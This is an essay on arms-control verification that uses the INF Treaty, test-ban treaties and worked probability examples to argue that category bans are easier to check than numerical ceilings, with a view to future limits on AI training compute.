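# Why outright category bans can be easier to verify than numerical ceilings

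## Bans, ceilings and thresholds, and what it means to verify them

In arms control, states, usually ones that distrust one another, agree to limit their weapons. Some agreements forbid a type of weapon completely, and others let each side keep a stated number. Negotiators have argued that a complete ban is easier to check because finding a single forbidden missile proves a breach. Under a numerical limit, inspectors who find a missile must also count the others to know whether the limit has been broken. Governments that wanted to restrain the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems would face the same choice. They could forbid the largest training runs outright or give each country an allowance of computing power, and it would matter a great deal which of these they could check.

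Verification means collecting evidence on whether a party keeps a rule, and judging that evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for the US Congress, divides the process into five stages. The parties write down what counts as compliance (treaty language), sensors and inspectors collect data (monitoring), and analysts interpret the data (analysis). Political leaders then judge whether a breach has occurred (evaluation) and decide what to do about it (resolution). Fetter and Oelrich, in *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, warn that verification rarely yields a plain yes or no, so the standard of proof is a political choice.

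A badly drafted rule can prevent verification from the start. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each at the end of 2012, but it contained no agreed definition of those warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service, each government declared the number it wanted to count, and neither could confirm the other's figure.

### Three kinds of rule

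A category ban prohibits every example of a defined kind of object or activity. The standard example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987 and which lapsed in August 2019. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* reproduces its terms, which gave both countries three years to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with the launchers and support equipment, and prohibited them from owning any after that.

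The edges of that category are numbers, and one might suspect that a verifier had to measure the range of every missile. For the missiles that existed in 1987 the parties avoided this by naming the models. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists four American ones, among them the Pershing II, and six Soviet ones, among them the SS-20. An inspector had to recognise a model, which is much easier than measuring how far it flies. (A newly designed missile was another matter, since the parties could disagree about its range.)

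A ceiling, or quota, permits a stated number or amount and forbids any more. New START, which the American and Russian presidents signed in April 2010, held each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. Ford (2010), a former senior US official for arms-control verification, points out in *Why Not Nuclear Disarmament?* that, by convention, a bomber able to carry many warheads counted as carrying one. So a verifier of a ceiling needs to know what counts as a unit and how many units exist. The INF Treaty nearly took this form. At Reykjavik in October 1986, as the Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021) recounts, the two sides agreed on equal ceilings of 100 warheads before later settling on zero.

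A threshold ban forbids an activity whenever a measured quantity exceeds a stated value. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. Each side could conduct any number of tests below that size, so the verifier needed a good estimate of each explosion's yield but did not need to count the tests.

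Measuring the yield of a distant test turned out to be hard, because the strength of the seismic signal varies with the density of the rock, the water in it and the depth of the water table. The parties therefore agreed to exchange geological data on their test sites and the stated yields of some tests, so that each could calibrate its instruments, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a short history by the Federation of American Scientists. The testing state's own engineers could not predict a yield exactly either, so the two governments agreed not to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them.

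The estimates still produced a false alarm. In 1987 President Reagan charged the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation of the treaty. Hafemeister, a physicist who was then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005) that the six agencies involved split three to three over the evidence and that Reagan broke the tie. The dispute depended on one correction factor, which accounted for the difference in geology between the American test site in Nevada and the Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The US government used a value that was much too low. The first President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at Semipalatinsk.

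The treaty finally entered into force that December with a much stronger protocol. To verify the 150-kiloton limit, the protocol provided for on-site inspection of any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, less than a quarter of that limit.

### Objects and uses

Each of these rules can apply to an object, such as a missile, or to a use, which is what somebody does with an object. An inspector can see, measure and count missiles, but a use may leave nothing to see.

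Nuclear explosives are dual-use, meaning that they have both lawful and forbidden uses. In the 1970s both superpowers wanted to keep the option of using them for engineering projects. But a 1976 White House text in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* acknowledges that the technology of a peaceful nuclear explosive does not differ in any essential way from that of a weapon. The negotiators therefore wrote a companion treaty that placed the same 150-kiloton limit on peaceful explosions, so a state could not escape the limit by calling a weapons test an engineering project.

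Negotiators have also tried to make a weapon's intended use visible. The SALT II treaty of 1979 set different limits for bombers that could carry nuclear-armed cruise missiles and bombers that could not, though the two might look alike from a distance. It therefore required visible differences in the shape of the aircraft, so that each side could tell them apart with its own sensors.

Negotiators also sometimes limited a different object from the one that worried them. Fetter and Oelrich explain that treaties limited missiles, submarines and bombers for decades because these were hard to hide, whereas satellites could not track individual nuclear warheads. This worked reasonably well, partly because a warhead without a long-range missile was far less dangerous in a sudden war. It was still a compromise, because limiting a visible stand-in reduces the danger only to the extent that the two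 are linked.

Where a material has a large civilian role, its presence alone may not be evidence of a breach. Uranium in a reactor, for example, is lawful in most countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, therefore has to track and account for nuclear material over time to establish that states use it only for peaceful purposes.

### What a party declared, and what it did not

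A verifier has to check that the items a party declared match its declaration in location, number and use, and also search for items it never declared. A covert stock, meaning forbidden items that a party keeps hidden, may be old weapons it failed to give up or new ones it made in secret. Making new weapons requires a working factory, while old ones can be kept in a shed, so the two leave different traces.

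The IAEA learned the importance of searching for undeclared items in 1991, when it uncovered a covert nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, a country under its inspection. Four years later, according to a US Department of Energy timeline (2021), its governing board reaffirmed that inspectors should verify the "correctness and completeness" of states' declarations, which means checking the declared items and also looking for undeclared ones.

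Completeness takes much longer to establish, even with wide rights of access, because inspectors have to show that something is absent from a whole country. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA had its fullest inspection rights in 137 states that year. The agency concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the declared material. It was not accusing these states of hiding anything, but it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed.

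Verifiers have a fairly small set of tools for the two tasks. One is national technical means, the satellites, radars and other sensors a state uses to watch another from outside its territory. *Technology and politics*, a mid-1980s chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the treaties of the 1970s relied on the phrase without defining it, partly because the United States did not want to list its secret systems. The parties did promise not to interfere with each other's sensors.

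On-site inspection puts people or instruments inside the other country, and it exists only where a treaty grants the right. It usually starts from a baseline declaration, the first inventory each party hands over. Inspectors check this inventory and compare later findings against it.

Portal monitoring is the permanent inspection of what leaves a factory through its gates. At the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, up to 30 resident American inspectors had the right to watch the gates and patrol the perimeter at all hours for up to 13 years. They could not go inside, according to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

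Thirty inspectors at the gates of Votkinsk could not detect a second, undeclared plant. To find one, a verifier depends on national technical means, informants and, where the treaty allows them, inspections of suspect sites. How well these work depends on what the verifier is looking for. A missile factory is large and needs railway lines, which makes it easier to find than shielded nuclear material. According to Ford, current sensors detect such material only from within a few feet.

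Verification tools also deter cheating. A government that wants to hide missiles from satellites and inspectors has to spend money building or altering facilities, and it may become less sure that the hidden weapons are worth having. The Congressional Research Service counts deterrence as a purpose of verification separate from detection.

### How much detection is enough

No treaty is perfectly verifiable. The practical question is what sort of breach a verifier must be able to catch, and how soon.

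The most demanding standard for verification is to detect every breach, however small. One extra long-range missile would change nothing between two arsenals of thousands of warheads, but it would raise doubts about the other side's good faith. SIPRI's chapter discusses a proposal to call such a missile "politically significant" and reserve "militarily significant" for violations that alter the balance of forces. A system designed to catch only militarily significant violations is cheaper and less intrusive, but it will miss the single missile.

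American policy settled on the less demanding answer and later tightened it. In the 1970s officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if the United States could detect militarily significant violations in time to offset them. The Reagan administration thought this too lax, because it believed the Soviet Union would break rules even where it gained no military advantage, and it adopted a new standard of "effective verification". Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser and negotiator in that administration, told the Senate in hearings on the INF Treaty that this meant the United States should detect any militarily significant breach of the treaty's limits early enough to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". This sounds much like the old standard, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the two seemed quite similar in practice.

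During the 1992 hearings on the START treaty, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added that the regime should enable the United States to detect "patterns of marginal violations" that pose no immediate risk to its security, as Hafemeister reports. A state that repeatedly exceeds a limit by a small amount might never commit a significant breach on any one occasion. American officials had already applied similar reasoning to the test ban when they told the Soviet Union that they would review each slight excess in case it was part of a general attempt to get around the limit. Ford calls the combined test the Nitze-Baker standard and considers it the closest thing to an official standard.

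Under this standard, timing matters as much as the size of a violation. A verifier who detects a large violation a week before it becomes usable has failed if the response takes a year. Nitze's wording guards against breakout, a rapid move from apparent compliance to a forbidden capability. SIPRI's chapter dismisses the breakout stories of its day, including one in which the Soviet Union hid 500 long-range missiles in ordinary-looking buildings. It proposes a working rule that the more a violation matters militarily, the less likely it is to stay secret. The rule is persuasive for missiles 25 to 30 metres long that also need crews and warheads, but much weaker where the forbidden item is small or a small amount of it is enough to matter.

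Detection also does not guarantee a response. Many American critics in the 1970s and 1980s held that their government would lack the means or the will to act on Soviet violations, and that its ability to detect them therefore hardly mattered. Nitze's standard assumes that the government would be willing to act.

### Computing terms, and the question

AI chips are processors designed for the large amounts of arithmetic that AI models require. Training creates or changes a model, and inference runs a finished one, for instance to answer a user's question. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often express computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

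In these terms, a prohibition on training runs above some number of FLOP is a threshold ban on a use, and an allowance of chips for each country is a ceiling on objects. Neither closely resembles the INF Treaty, which banned named models of missile, so the negotiators' argument for zero can't be applied to AI without further argument. For both missiles and chips, the question is which form of rule requires the verifier to find out less, and under what conditions.

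## Why one sighting can prove a breach of a ban but not of a ceiling

Maynard Glitman, who negotiated the INF Treaty for the United States, said in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that he thought banning the missiles entirely would make the treaty far easier to verify. If each side may keep 100 missiles, inspectors who see one have to make sure that it is not the 101st. If none are allowed, "if you see one, it's a violation". His team had devised technical ways of dealing with the 101st missile, which a ban made unnecessary. He also expected a ban to require fewer inspections.

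Under a ceiling of 100 missiles, the 101st looks exactly like the others, so seeing it does not prove a breach. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, imagine inspectors who find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. These figures add up to 120, but the owner might have only 50 missiles and have moved them between visits. Inspecting every site on the same day would settle the matter, but it would require a great many inspectors and reveal where all the missiles were at one moment, which is what an enemy planning a surprise attack would most like to know.

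### A worked example

Suppose that a state secretly keeps 20 missiles, and that the other side has a 5% chance of spotting each one in the course of a year. Suppose also that the sightings are independent, meaning that spotting one missile makes it no more and no less likely that the observers will spot another. They have a 95% chance of missing any given missile. Their chance of missing all 20 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. Under a ban, one sighting is enough, so the chance of proof within the year is

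1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Now suppose the treaty sets a ceiling of 100, and the state deploys 100 lawful missiles in addition to the 20 it hides. If the observers have the same 5% chance of spotting each of the 120, they will see about six in a year. On average, five of the six will be lawful and one will not, but the observers can't tell which. To prove a breach by counting, they would have to see 101 missiles at the same moment, and at these odds that will practically never happen.

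The number of sightings is also very weak statistical evidence. Even if observers knew that their detection rate was exactly 5% a year, they would expect five sightings from a state with the permitted 100 missiles and six from a state with 120. But the state with 100 would produce six or more sightings in about 38% of years by chance.

Fetter and Garwin proposed tags as a way to recover part of what a ceiling loses. The verifying side supplies 100 tags that are very hard to copy or move, and the owner attaches one to each lawful missile. A missile without a tag is then illegal, whatever the total, so the ceiling has become, in their phrase, "a ban on untagged items". The drawback is that somebody has to get close enough to check the tag. If one sighting in five is that close, the chance of catching each hidden missile falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of proof within the year is

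1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

It would take about five such years to match what the ban achieves in one. The gap depends on how many missiles the state hides:

| Missiles hidden | Chance of proof in a year under a ban | Under a ceiling of 100, with tags | Under a ceiling of 100, without tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | practically none |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | practically none |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | practically none |
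| 50 | 92% | 39% | practically none |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | practically none |

Fetter and Garwin's own calculation is more favorable to tags because it has inspectors search the area where the missiles operate. They assume that this area contains 100 untagged missiles, and that each inspection covers 1% of the ground and has a 20% chance of finding each missile there. Four inspections a year would then give an 80% chance of finding an illegal missile within two years, however many missiles the treaty allowed. Much of that chance comes from the size of the violation. With ten untagged missiles instead of 100, the same eight inspections would have only about a 15% chance of finding one.

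Assuming that the chances of finding each missile are independent also makes a ban look easier to verify than it is. A government that wanted to hide 20 missiles might well put them all in one building. If observers had a 5% chance of finding that building, they would have a 5% chance of proving a breach, however many missiles were inside.

A sighting may also fall short of proof. Fetter and Garwin doubt that inspectors would ever see an untagged missile, because its owner would find an excuse to delay or refuse the visit. The verifying side would then have to act on the refusal, which is weaker evidence. The same applies to inspections under a ban. Satellite photographs don't need the owner's permission, but according to SIPRI's chapter on verification, judging a violation usually involves far more than displaying a photograph of a prohibited object. So the 64% is the chance of obtaining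 a sighting that ought to be conclusive, though other governments might still not accept it.

### What else a ban saves

To verify a ceiling, inspectors have to keep a running inventory. They need to know when the owner builds a lawful item, moves it, sends it for repair or scraps it, since each of these changes the count at some site. The work can be enormous. Fetter and Garwin (1990) estimated in *Tags* that a treaty then under negotiation on conventional forces in Europe might limit more than 140,000 items in 21 countries. A ban also starts with an inventory, because the parties have to know what to destroy, but after the destruction there is nothing left to update.

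A ban also makes it harder to hide the activities that keep a weapon useful. Missiles need trained crews, repair workshops and test flights to show that they still work. Under a ceiling, all of this is lawful and can serve as cover for cheating. In their 1989 chapter, Fetter and Garwin describe a cheater who trains troops openly on the tagged weapons and hides an untagged stockpile until shortly before a war. They call the chance to train on lawful weapons of the same type a "possibly decisive difference" between a ceiling and a ban. Under a ban, the cheater has to train the crews in secret too. Test flights are particularly hard to hide, and a missile is less useful if its owner dares not test it.

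American officials used this reasoning in August 1987, when they reduced their inspection demands for the INF Treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, a State Department spokeswoman said that there are fewer opportunities for illegal activity once "an entire class of missiles and its infrastructure" is gone.

Counting rules also matter less under a ban. Under a ceiling, the parties must agree on whether a missile under repair counts and how many warheads to assign to a bomber that can carry several (New START assigned one). A party with no bombers has zero bomber warheads under any counting rule.

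Complicated rules give a reluctant party openings to exploit. In *Wellen and Ford*, a published exchange on verification, former verification official Ford recalls that the Soviets were always testing what they could get away with under START's "amazingly arcane and complicated" procedures. He says he had also heard of problems with the INF Treaty, so a ban did not end such disputes.

### Schelling on "none" and "some"

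The economist Thomas Schelling had a different reason for thinking that "none" is a better line than "some". In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) considers why the armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas. Their agreement was largely unspoken, so each side had to guess which rule the other would keep. A rule allowing some gas would have needed to specify how much, where and in what circumstances. It could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only by the defending side or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have been fairer than a complete prohibition, but neither side could be confident that the other had chosen the same one. Both could expect the other to think of "no gas", which required no further detail.

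To test the idea, Schelling suggests asking several people to write out, separately and in as much detail as they like, a limit on the use of nuclear weapons. They win a prize only if they all write the same thing. He predicts that people who propose simple, all-or-nothing limits will find others who agree with them, while those who propose, say, a maximum bomb size will find few or none. He claims only that this kind of simplicity can be observed, not that the exercise proves which limits would last in a war.

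Schelling also thought such lines are easier to hold. A bargainer who comes down from 60% to 50% can plausibly stop there, whereas one who comes down to 49% looks ready to keep sliding. He applies the same thought to a limited number of nuclear strikes in a later book, *Arms and Influence*, which is excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026): "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?"

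This is an argument about agreement more than about detection. Schelling writes that making violations easy to recognise is only part of the reason for preferring sharp lines. His examples are mostly limits that enemies reached without talking, and he expects the obvious answer to have less influence when they can talk. Negotiators with months to talk can write down a number, such as 100 or 1,550, and define what it refers to, so a written ceiling can be a perfectly clear rule.

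Schelling helps Glitman's case on what happens after a sighting. A state caught with three missiles under a ban has a harder time explaining them than a state caught with 103 under a limit of 100, which can blame a clerical error or a delay in scrapping, perhaps truthfully. This matters because inspection seems to do little to discourage states from bending the rules slightly. *Verification*, the SIPRI book that contains the chapter on verification and politics, concludes that the risk of detection deters militarily significant secret violations, but finds no significant deterrent effect on minor stretching of limits or on self-serving readings of ambiguous provisions.

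### Four conditions

Glitman's argument assumes more than the number zero. For a single sighting to settle the matter, and for the absence of sightings to be reassuring, four things have to be true:

1. No lawful examples of the item remain.
2. An observer can recognise a banned item as banned.
3. The factories, crews and other support for the item have no lawful reason to continue.
4. Any remnants that escape detection are too few to matter.

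The worked example shows how much depends on each of them.

Allowing even one missile makes a breach much harder to prove. Suppose the treaty lets the state keep one missile for a museum and move it around. If someone sees one missile, the owner can say it is the museum piece, so observers need to see two at the same moment. If the state also has 20 illegal missiles, and each of the 21 has a 5% chance of appearing in the same set of satellite photographs, the chance that the set proves a breach is 28%, compared with 64% under a ban without exceptions. With five lawful missiles, observers need to see six at once, and the chance falls to about 0.1%.

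The parties can solve most of this problem by requiring the exempt missile to stay in one declared building, because a missile seen anywhere else is then illegal. The Congressional Research Service lists rules that keep treaty-limited weapons in specified places among the "collateral constraints" that make a treaty easier to check.

Observers cannot reliably recognize a banned item that looks like a lawful one. Suppose the state with 20 hidden missiles also owns 400 lawful missiles of another type that looks the same from a distance. Observers would see about 21 missiles in a year, 20 of them lawful. If one sighting in five is close enough to tell the types apart, the chance of proving a breach that year is 18%, the same as for a ceiling with tags. Fetter and Garwin cite cruise missiles as a real example because the nuclear and conventional versions are nearly indistinguishable.

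Sometimes a sighting can't prove a breach, because the forbidden property is invisible. The United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile called the 9M729. By early 2018 Russian officials were saying that its range was no more than 500 kilometres, which would have made the missile lawful. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2018) pointed out that what mattered was how far the missile could fly, and suggested that Russia show one to American experts, who could look at features such as the size of its fuel tanks. That would have required Russia's cooperation. An American official who recalls the dispute in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) had raised the missile with Russian counterparts more than 20 times. The treaty's routine on-site inspections had ended in May 2001, which left far fewer people in a position to see anything during the ban's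 remaining 18 years.

Finding support facilities helps prove a breach only if the state has no lawful reason to run them. Suppose that the 20 missiles need a secret repair depot and a secret training ground, and that observers have a 20% chance of discovering each in a year. If the treaty bans these facilities too, as the INF Treaty banned support equipment along with the missiles, finding either one proves a breach, and the chance of proof rises from 64% to 77%. If the state may lawfully run depots and training grounds, finding them proves nothing and the chance stays at 64%.

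It may drop further, because the hidden missiles can now use the lawful depots and spend less time in the open. If that reduces the chance of spotting each missile from 5% to 2%, the chance of proof is only 33%. The INF Treaty met this condition imperfectly. The Soviet plant that had assembled SS-20s could easily have assembled more, so American inspectors stayed at its gates.

The fourth condition concerns what the observers miss. In the example, they have a 36% chance of seeing nothing all year, in which case the state still has its 20 missiles. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* conceded that the INF Treaty's inspections could not guarantee that the Soviet Union had no missile hidden on its territory. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nitze defended the treaty before the Senate in 1988 by expressing high but not perfect confidence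 that the Soviets could not deploy a "militarily meaningful" force for any length of time without giving some sign of it. He credited the clarity of the treaty's text as well as its inspections.

His confidence makes sense for missiles, since a large hidden force is much more likely to be seen than a small one. If each missile had a 5% chance of being spotted within a year, observers would almost certainly spot at least one of 100, but there would be an 81% chance that a hidden force of only four went unseen. Four medium-range missiles would have added little to the Soviet arsenal of 1987, which still contained thousands of long-range warheads. If four of some other weapon were enough to decide a war, the same kind of ban and inspectors would offer very little protection.

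## The INF Treaty: from a ceiling of 100 warheads to zero

Between October 1986 and December 1987, American and Soviet negotiators wrote two rules for the same missiles, first a ceiling of 100 warheads on each side and then a complete ban. They had to plan how to verify both, so their drafts show what verification of each rule would have required. The comparison is imperfect because the two governments were also deciding in those months how many foreign inspectors they could tolerate at home.

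### The Reykjavik ceiling

The negotiations began because of the SS-20, a missile the Soviet Union started to deploy in 1977. It could carry three warheads about 5,000 kilometres, and its crews could move and hide it because its launcher was a vehicle. By January 1985 the Soviet Union had at least 396 SS-20 launchers at operational bases, according to *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), a history of the talks that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency prepared for the Senate.

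President Reagan proposed eliminating all such missiles in November 1981. When the Soviet Union refused, the United States offered an equal ceiling instead, and in 1983 its negotiators suggested levels between 50 and 450 warheads. The Soviet Union rejected every figure because it would not accept any such American missiles in Europe.

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in principle on 100 warheads each, with none in Europe. The Soviet Union could keep its warheads in Asia, on 33 SS-20s, and the United States could keep its own on US territory. They also agreed on the outline of a verification system. The two sides would exchange data before and after the reductions and watch each other destroy the surplus missiles. Each would then monitor the other's remaining missiles and the facilities that served them.

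The United States proposed detailed verification rules in March 1987. Each side would declare its missile sites and keep no missiles anywhere else. Inspectors could visit declared sites at short notice, stay permanently at some of them, and visit suspicious undeclared sites. During test flights, each side would broadcast its engineering measurements without encryption.

Confining the missiles to declared places would have given the ceiling some of the advantages of a ban. An SS-20 on a road in European Russia would have been illegal under either rule, so a single sighting could have proved a breach. But the 33 lawful missiles would still have needed crews, spare parts and test flights. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency notes that as long as both sides expected to keep some missiles, they could not ban production or flight-testing. Seeing a new SS-20 leave its factory would therefore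 not have proved a breach.

### How Moscow came to accept zero

When Secretary of State George Shultz visited Moscow in April 1987, his delegation told the Soviets that giving up their last 100 warheads would simplify the hardest verification problems. American negotiators in Geneva made the same argument in the following weeks.

On 22 July, Gorbachev told an Indonesian newspaper that he would accept a "global double zero". This meant eliminating two classes of missile everywhere, those with ranges of 1,000 to 5,500 kilometres and those with ranges of 500 to 1,000. The White House welcomed the news the same day in a statement held by the Reagan Library (1987), saying that eliminating the longer-range class would reduce the nuclear threat to Europe and Asia and "facilitate verification as well".

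There is little sign that easier verification persuaded Moscow. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Yields on Mid-Range Missiles* reported that Gorbachev presented the decision as a concession to Asian countries. The Soviets also disliked the United States' claim that it had the right to station its 100 warheads in Alaska, within range of Soviet territory. According to Soviet records cited by the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, Gorbachev gave the Politburo another reason on 9 July: including shorter-range missiles would "deliver a blow" to a version of the American Pershing missile in West Germany.

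The United States had wanted zero since 1981 for military and political reasons. This gave it a motive to promote zero as easier to verify, so its claim needs checking against the inspections the two sides later negotiated.

### What Washington dropped in August

In August 1987 the United States gave Soviet negotiators a shorter list of inspections, which dropped the plan to station inspectors at missile plants. According to the Los Angeles Times, these inspectors would have tracked weapons from factory to deployment to enforce the 100-warhead limit. State Department spokeswoman Phyllis Oakley said a ban made them unnecessary because the factory itself would have to be dismantled. The new plan also allowed far fewer surprise inspections of places where one side suspected illegal activity.

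The first change follows from the move to zero, since nobody needs to count the output of a factory that is banned from producing anything. The second does not, because a state could hide an SS-20 in an undeclared warehouse under either a ceiling or a ban, and the other side would need a right to look inside.

Another reason American officials wanted fewer inspections was that the Soviets would get the same rights. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger warned that Moscow might use verification to acquire American technology, and the European governments that had agreed to host American missiles raised questions about inspections on their territory. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history, the United States weighed the value of visiting suspect sites against Soviet access to sensitive facilities and private property in America, and decided against inspections "anywhere,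 anytime".

In a December 1987 speech, now in the CIA's files, the arms-control adviser Paul Nitze said that only inspections with no right of refusal could offer any hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles. He did not think it was in America's interest to give the Soviets that right to inspect.

The National Security Archive reports that the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting their proposal for inspections at any time and place. That acceptance may have forced Washington to reconsider it. Oakley denied that the August plan was a retreat, and the move to zero probably made some of the visits less necessary. But Washington's willingness to give them up is weak evidence that a ban needs fewer inspections, because Washington had come to fear the inspections.

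By December the negotiators had restored part of what the August plan removed and dropped the suspect-site visits altogether. The main differences between the two regimes were these:

| | Ceiling of 100 warheads (US proposals, March 1987) | Zero (the treaty of December 1987) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful missiles at the end | 33 SS-20s in Soviet Asia, and American missiles with 100 warheads on US territory | None |
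| Production and test flights | Lawful | Banned |
| Resident inspectors at missile plants | Yes | Yes, at one plant in each country |
| Short-notice visits to declared sites | Yes | Yes, for 13 years |
| Visits to undeclared suspect sites | Yes | No |

### Thirteen years of inspections

When Reagan announced the revised American draft in September 1987, he promised "the most stringent verification regime of any arms control agreement in history", according to a second statement in the Reagan Library. His officials were saying that a limit of zero had made verification simpler. Both claims could be true, because Reagan was comparing the draft with earlier treaties and his officials were comparing it with a ceiling of 100 warheads.

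The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988. Within three years the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, a total of 2,692, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s and 718 shorter-range SS-12s. More than half of the American missiles were ground-launched cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft.

During those three years inspectors still had to count. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes the treaty's temporary ceilings. After 29 months, each side's deployed longer-range missiles could carry no more than 180 warheads, or 200 including those on missiles in storage. Each side had to give 30 days' notice before it began destroying missiles, report completed movements within 48 hours, and update its whole inventory every six months. Under the Reykjavik formula, such accounting would have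 continued for as long as the two sides kept their 100 warheads.

Inspectors first checked the initial inventories. In 60 days American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, while Soviet teams made 31 inspections of American sites. Other teams then watched the destruction of the missiles and launchers and confirmed that closed bases had closed. An American inspection official said in *Challenges for the 1990s* that his agency recorded what it found and sent the data to Washington, where others judged whether the Soviets were complying.

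The short-notice inspections were meant to catch missiles returning to their old sites. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspectors named the site within four hours of landing, and their hosts had to take them there within a day.

The two sides had disagreed about what the inspectors should do. The Soviets at first expected them to count the missiles their hosts showed them. The Americans wanted them to look for others, and eventually won the right to inspect any structure or object at the site that could contain a banned missile or launcher.

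By the time these rights expired on 31 May 2001, the United States had made 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states had made 540. Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) gives the total as 1,391.

That was a large undertaking for the time. The main earlier agreement with on-site inspections, a 1986 accord that let small teams observe big military exercises in Europe, had led to five inspections in 1987. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Harahan's official history of the American inspection agency, reports early estimates that the job would take up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. So a ban on a few models of missile, all of them large and familiar to the other side, was still expensive to verify, but it had the advantage that most of the work came to an end.

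### Why inspectors returned to the factory gate

The August plan assumed that the SS-20 factory would close. In October 1987, shortly before Shultz visited Moscow again, the Soviets explained why it would stay open. They said the first stage of the SS-20 was "outwardly similar, though not interchangeable" with that of the SS-25. The SS-25 was lawful because it was an intercontinental missile, with a range above the treaty's limit. The Soviets had assembled both missiles at Votkinsk, and an inspector could not easily tell their first stages apart by eye.

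Votkinsk could therefore stay open and keep shipping large missiles in closed canisters, any of which might contain an SS-20. On 24 November the two sides agreed that American inspectors would live at the Votkinsk gates. In return, Soviet inspectors would live at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made parts of the American Pershing II.

Accounts differ on who wanted the inspections. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency says that the Soviets proposed them, returning to an earlier American idea. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that US negotiators had insisted on access to Votkinsk (*San Diego Plant Apparently Included*, 1987). They said the Soviets thought the Americans were bluffing about admitting Soviet inspectors to US plants, and gave way only in the last minutes of the talks. Moscow may have proposed the inspections in principle in October and then resisted the terms.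 Both accounts give the resemblance between the two missiles as the reason for the inspections.

The inspectors could image the inside of every missile canister that left the plant and have up to eight canisters a year opened to measure the stages. The SS-25's resemblance to the SS-20 also made verification harder at the SS-25 bases, where satellites could not see through the garage roofs. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviets to open the roofs and bring the missiles outside, so that satellites could help determine whether any were SS-20s.

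Judged by the four conditions, the SS-25 made a banned missile hard to recognise and gave the factory that made it a lawful reason to keep operating. The ban was still easier for inspectors to verify than a ceiling. Under a ceiling, they would have had to record each SS-20 that left Votkinsk and compare the total with the missiles deployed, stored and scrapped elsewhere. Under the ban, they only had to check that no missile leaving Votkinsk was an SS-20, and a single SS-20 would have proved a violation.

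### How many SS-20s were there?

American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the Soviets had left SS-20s off their declaration. In November 1987 the House Intelligence Committee warned of gaps in the U.S. ability to monitor stored missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns*.

The Soviets declared about 650 SS-20s. American estimates differed widely, according to a February 1988 article in the New York City Tribune. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau had expected 550 to 600, were embarrassed when the Soviets declared more, and raised their figure to 700. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 1,000 to 1,200. A draft of the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by all the agencies, gave 950.

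| Estimate | SS-20s | Undeclared missiles implied | Warheads they could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, revised | 700 | 50 | 150 |
| Draft joint estimate | 950 | 300 | 900 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 1,000–1,200 | 350–550 | 1,050–1,650 |

The exact figures deserve some caution because the Tribune relied on unnamed sources, who also claimed that Frank Carlucci, Weinberger's successor as defense secretary, had pressed the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) to lower its estimate. But the dispute itself was public. The Christian Science Monitor reported in the same weeks that Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, accused the Soviets of concealing between 165 and 300 SS-20s. Helms relied on an earlier DIA estimate, and officials responded with the CIA's lower one.

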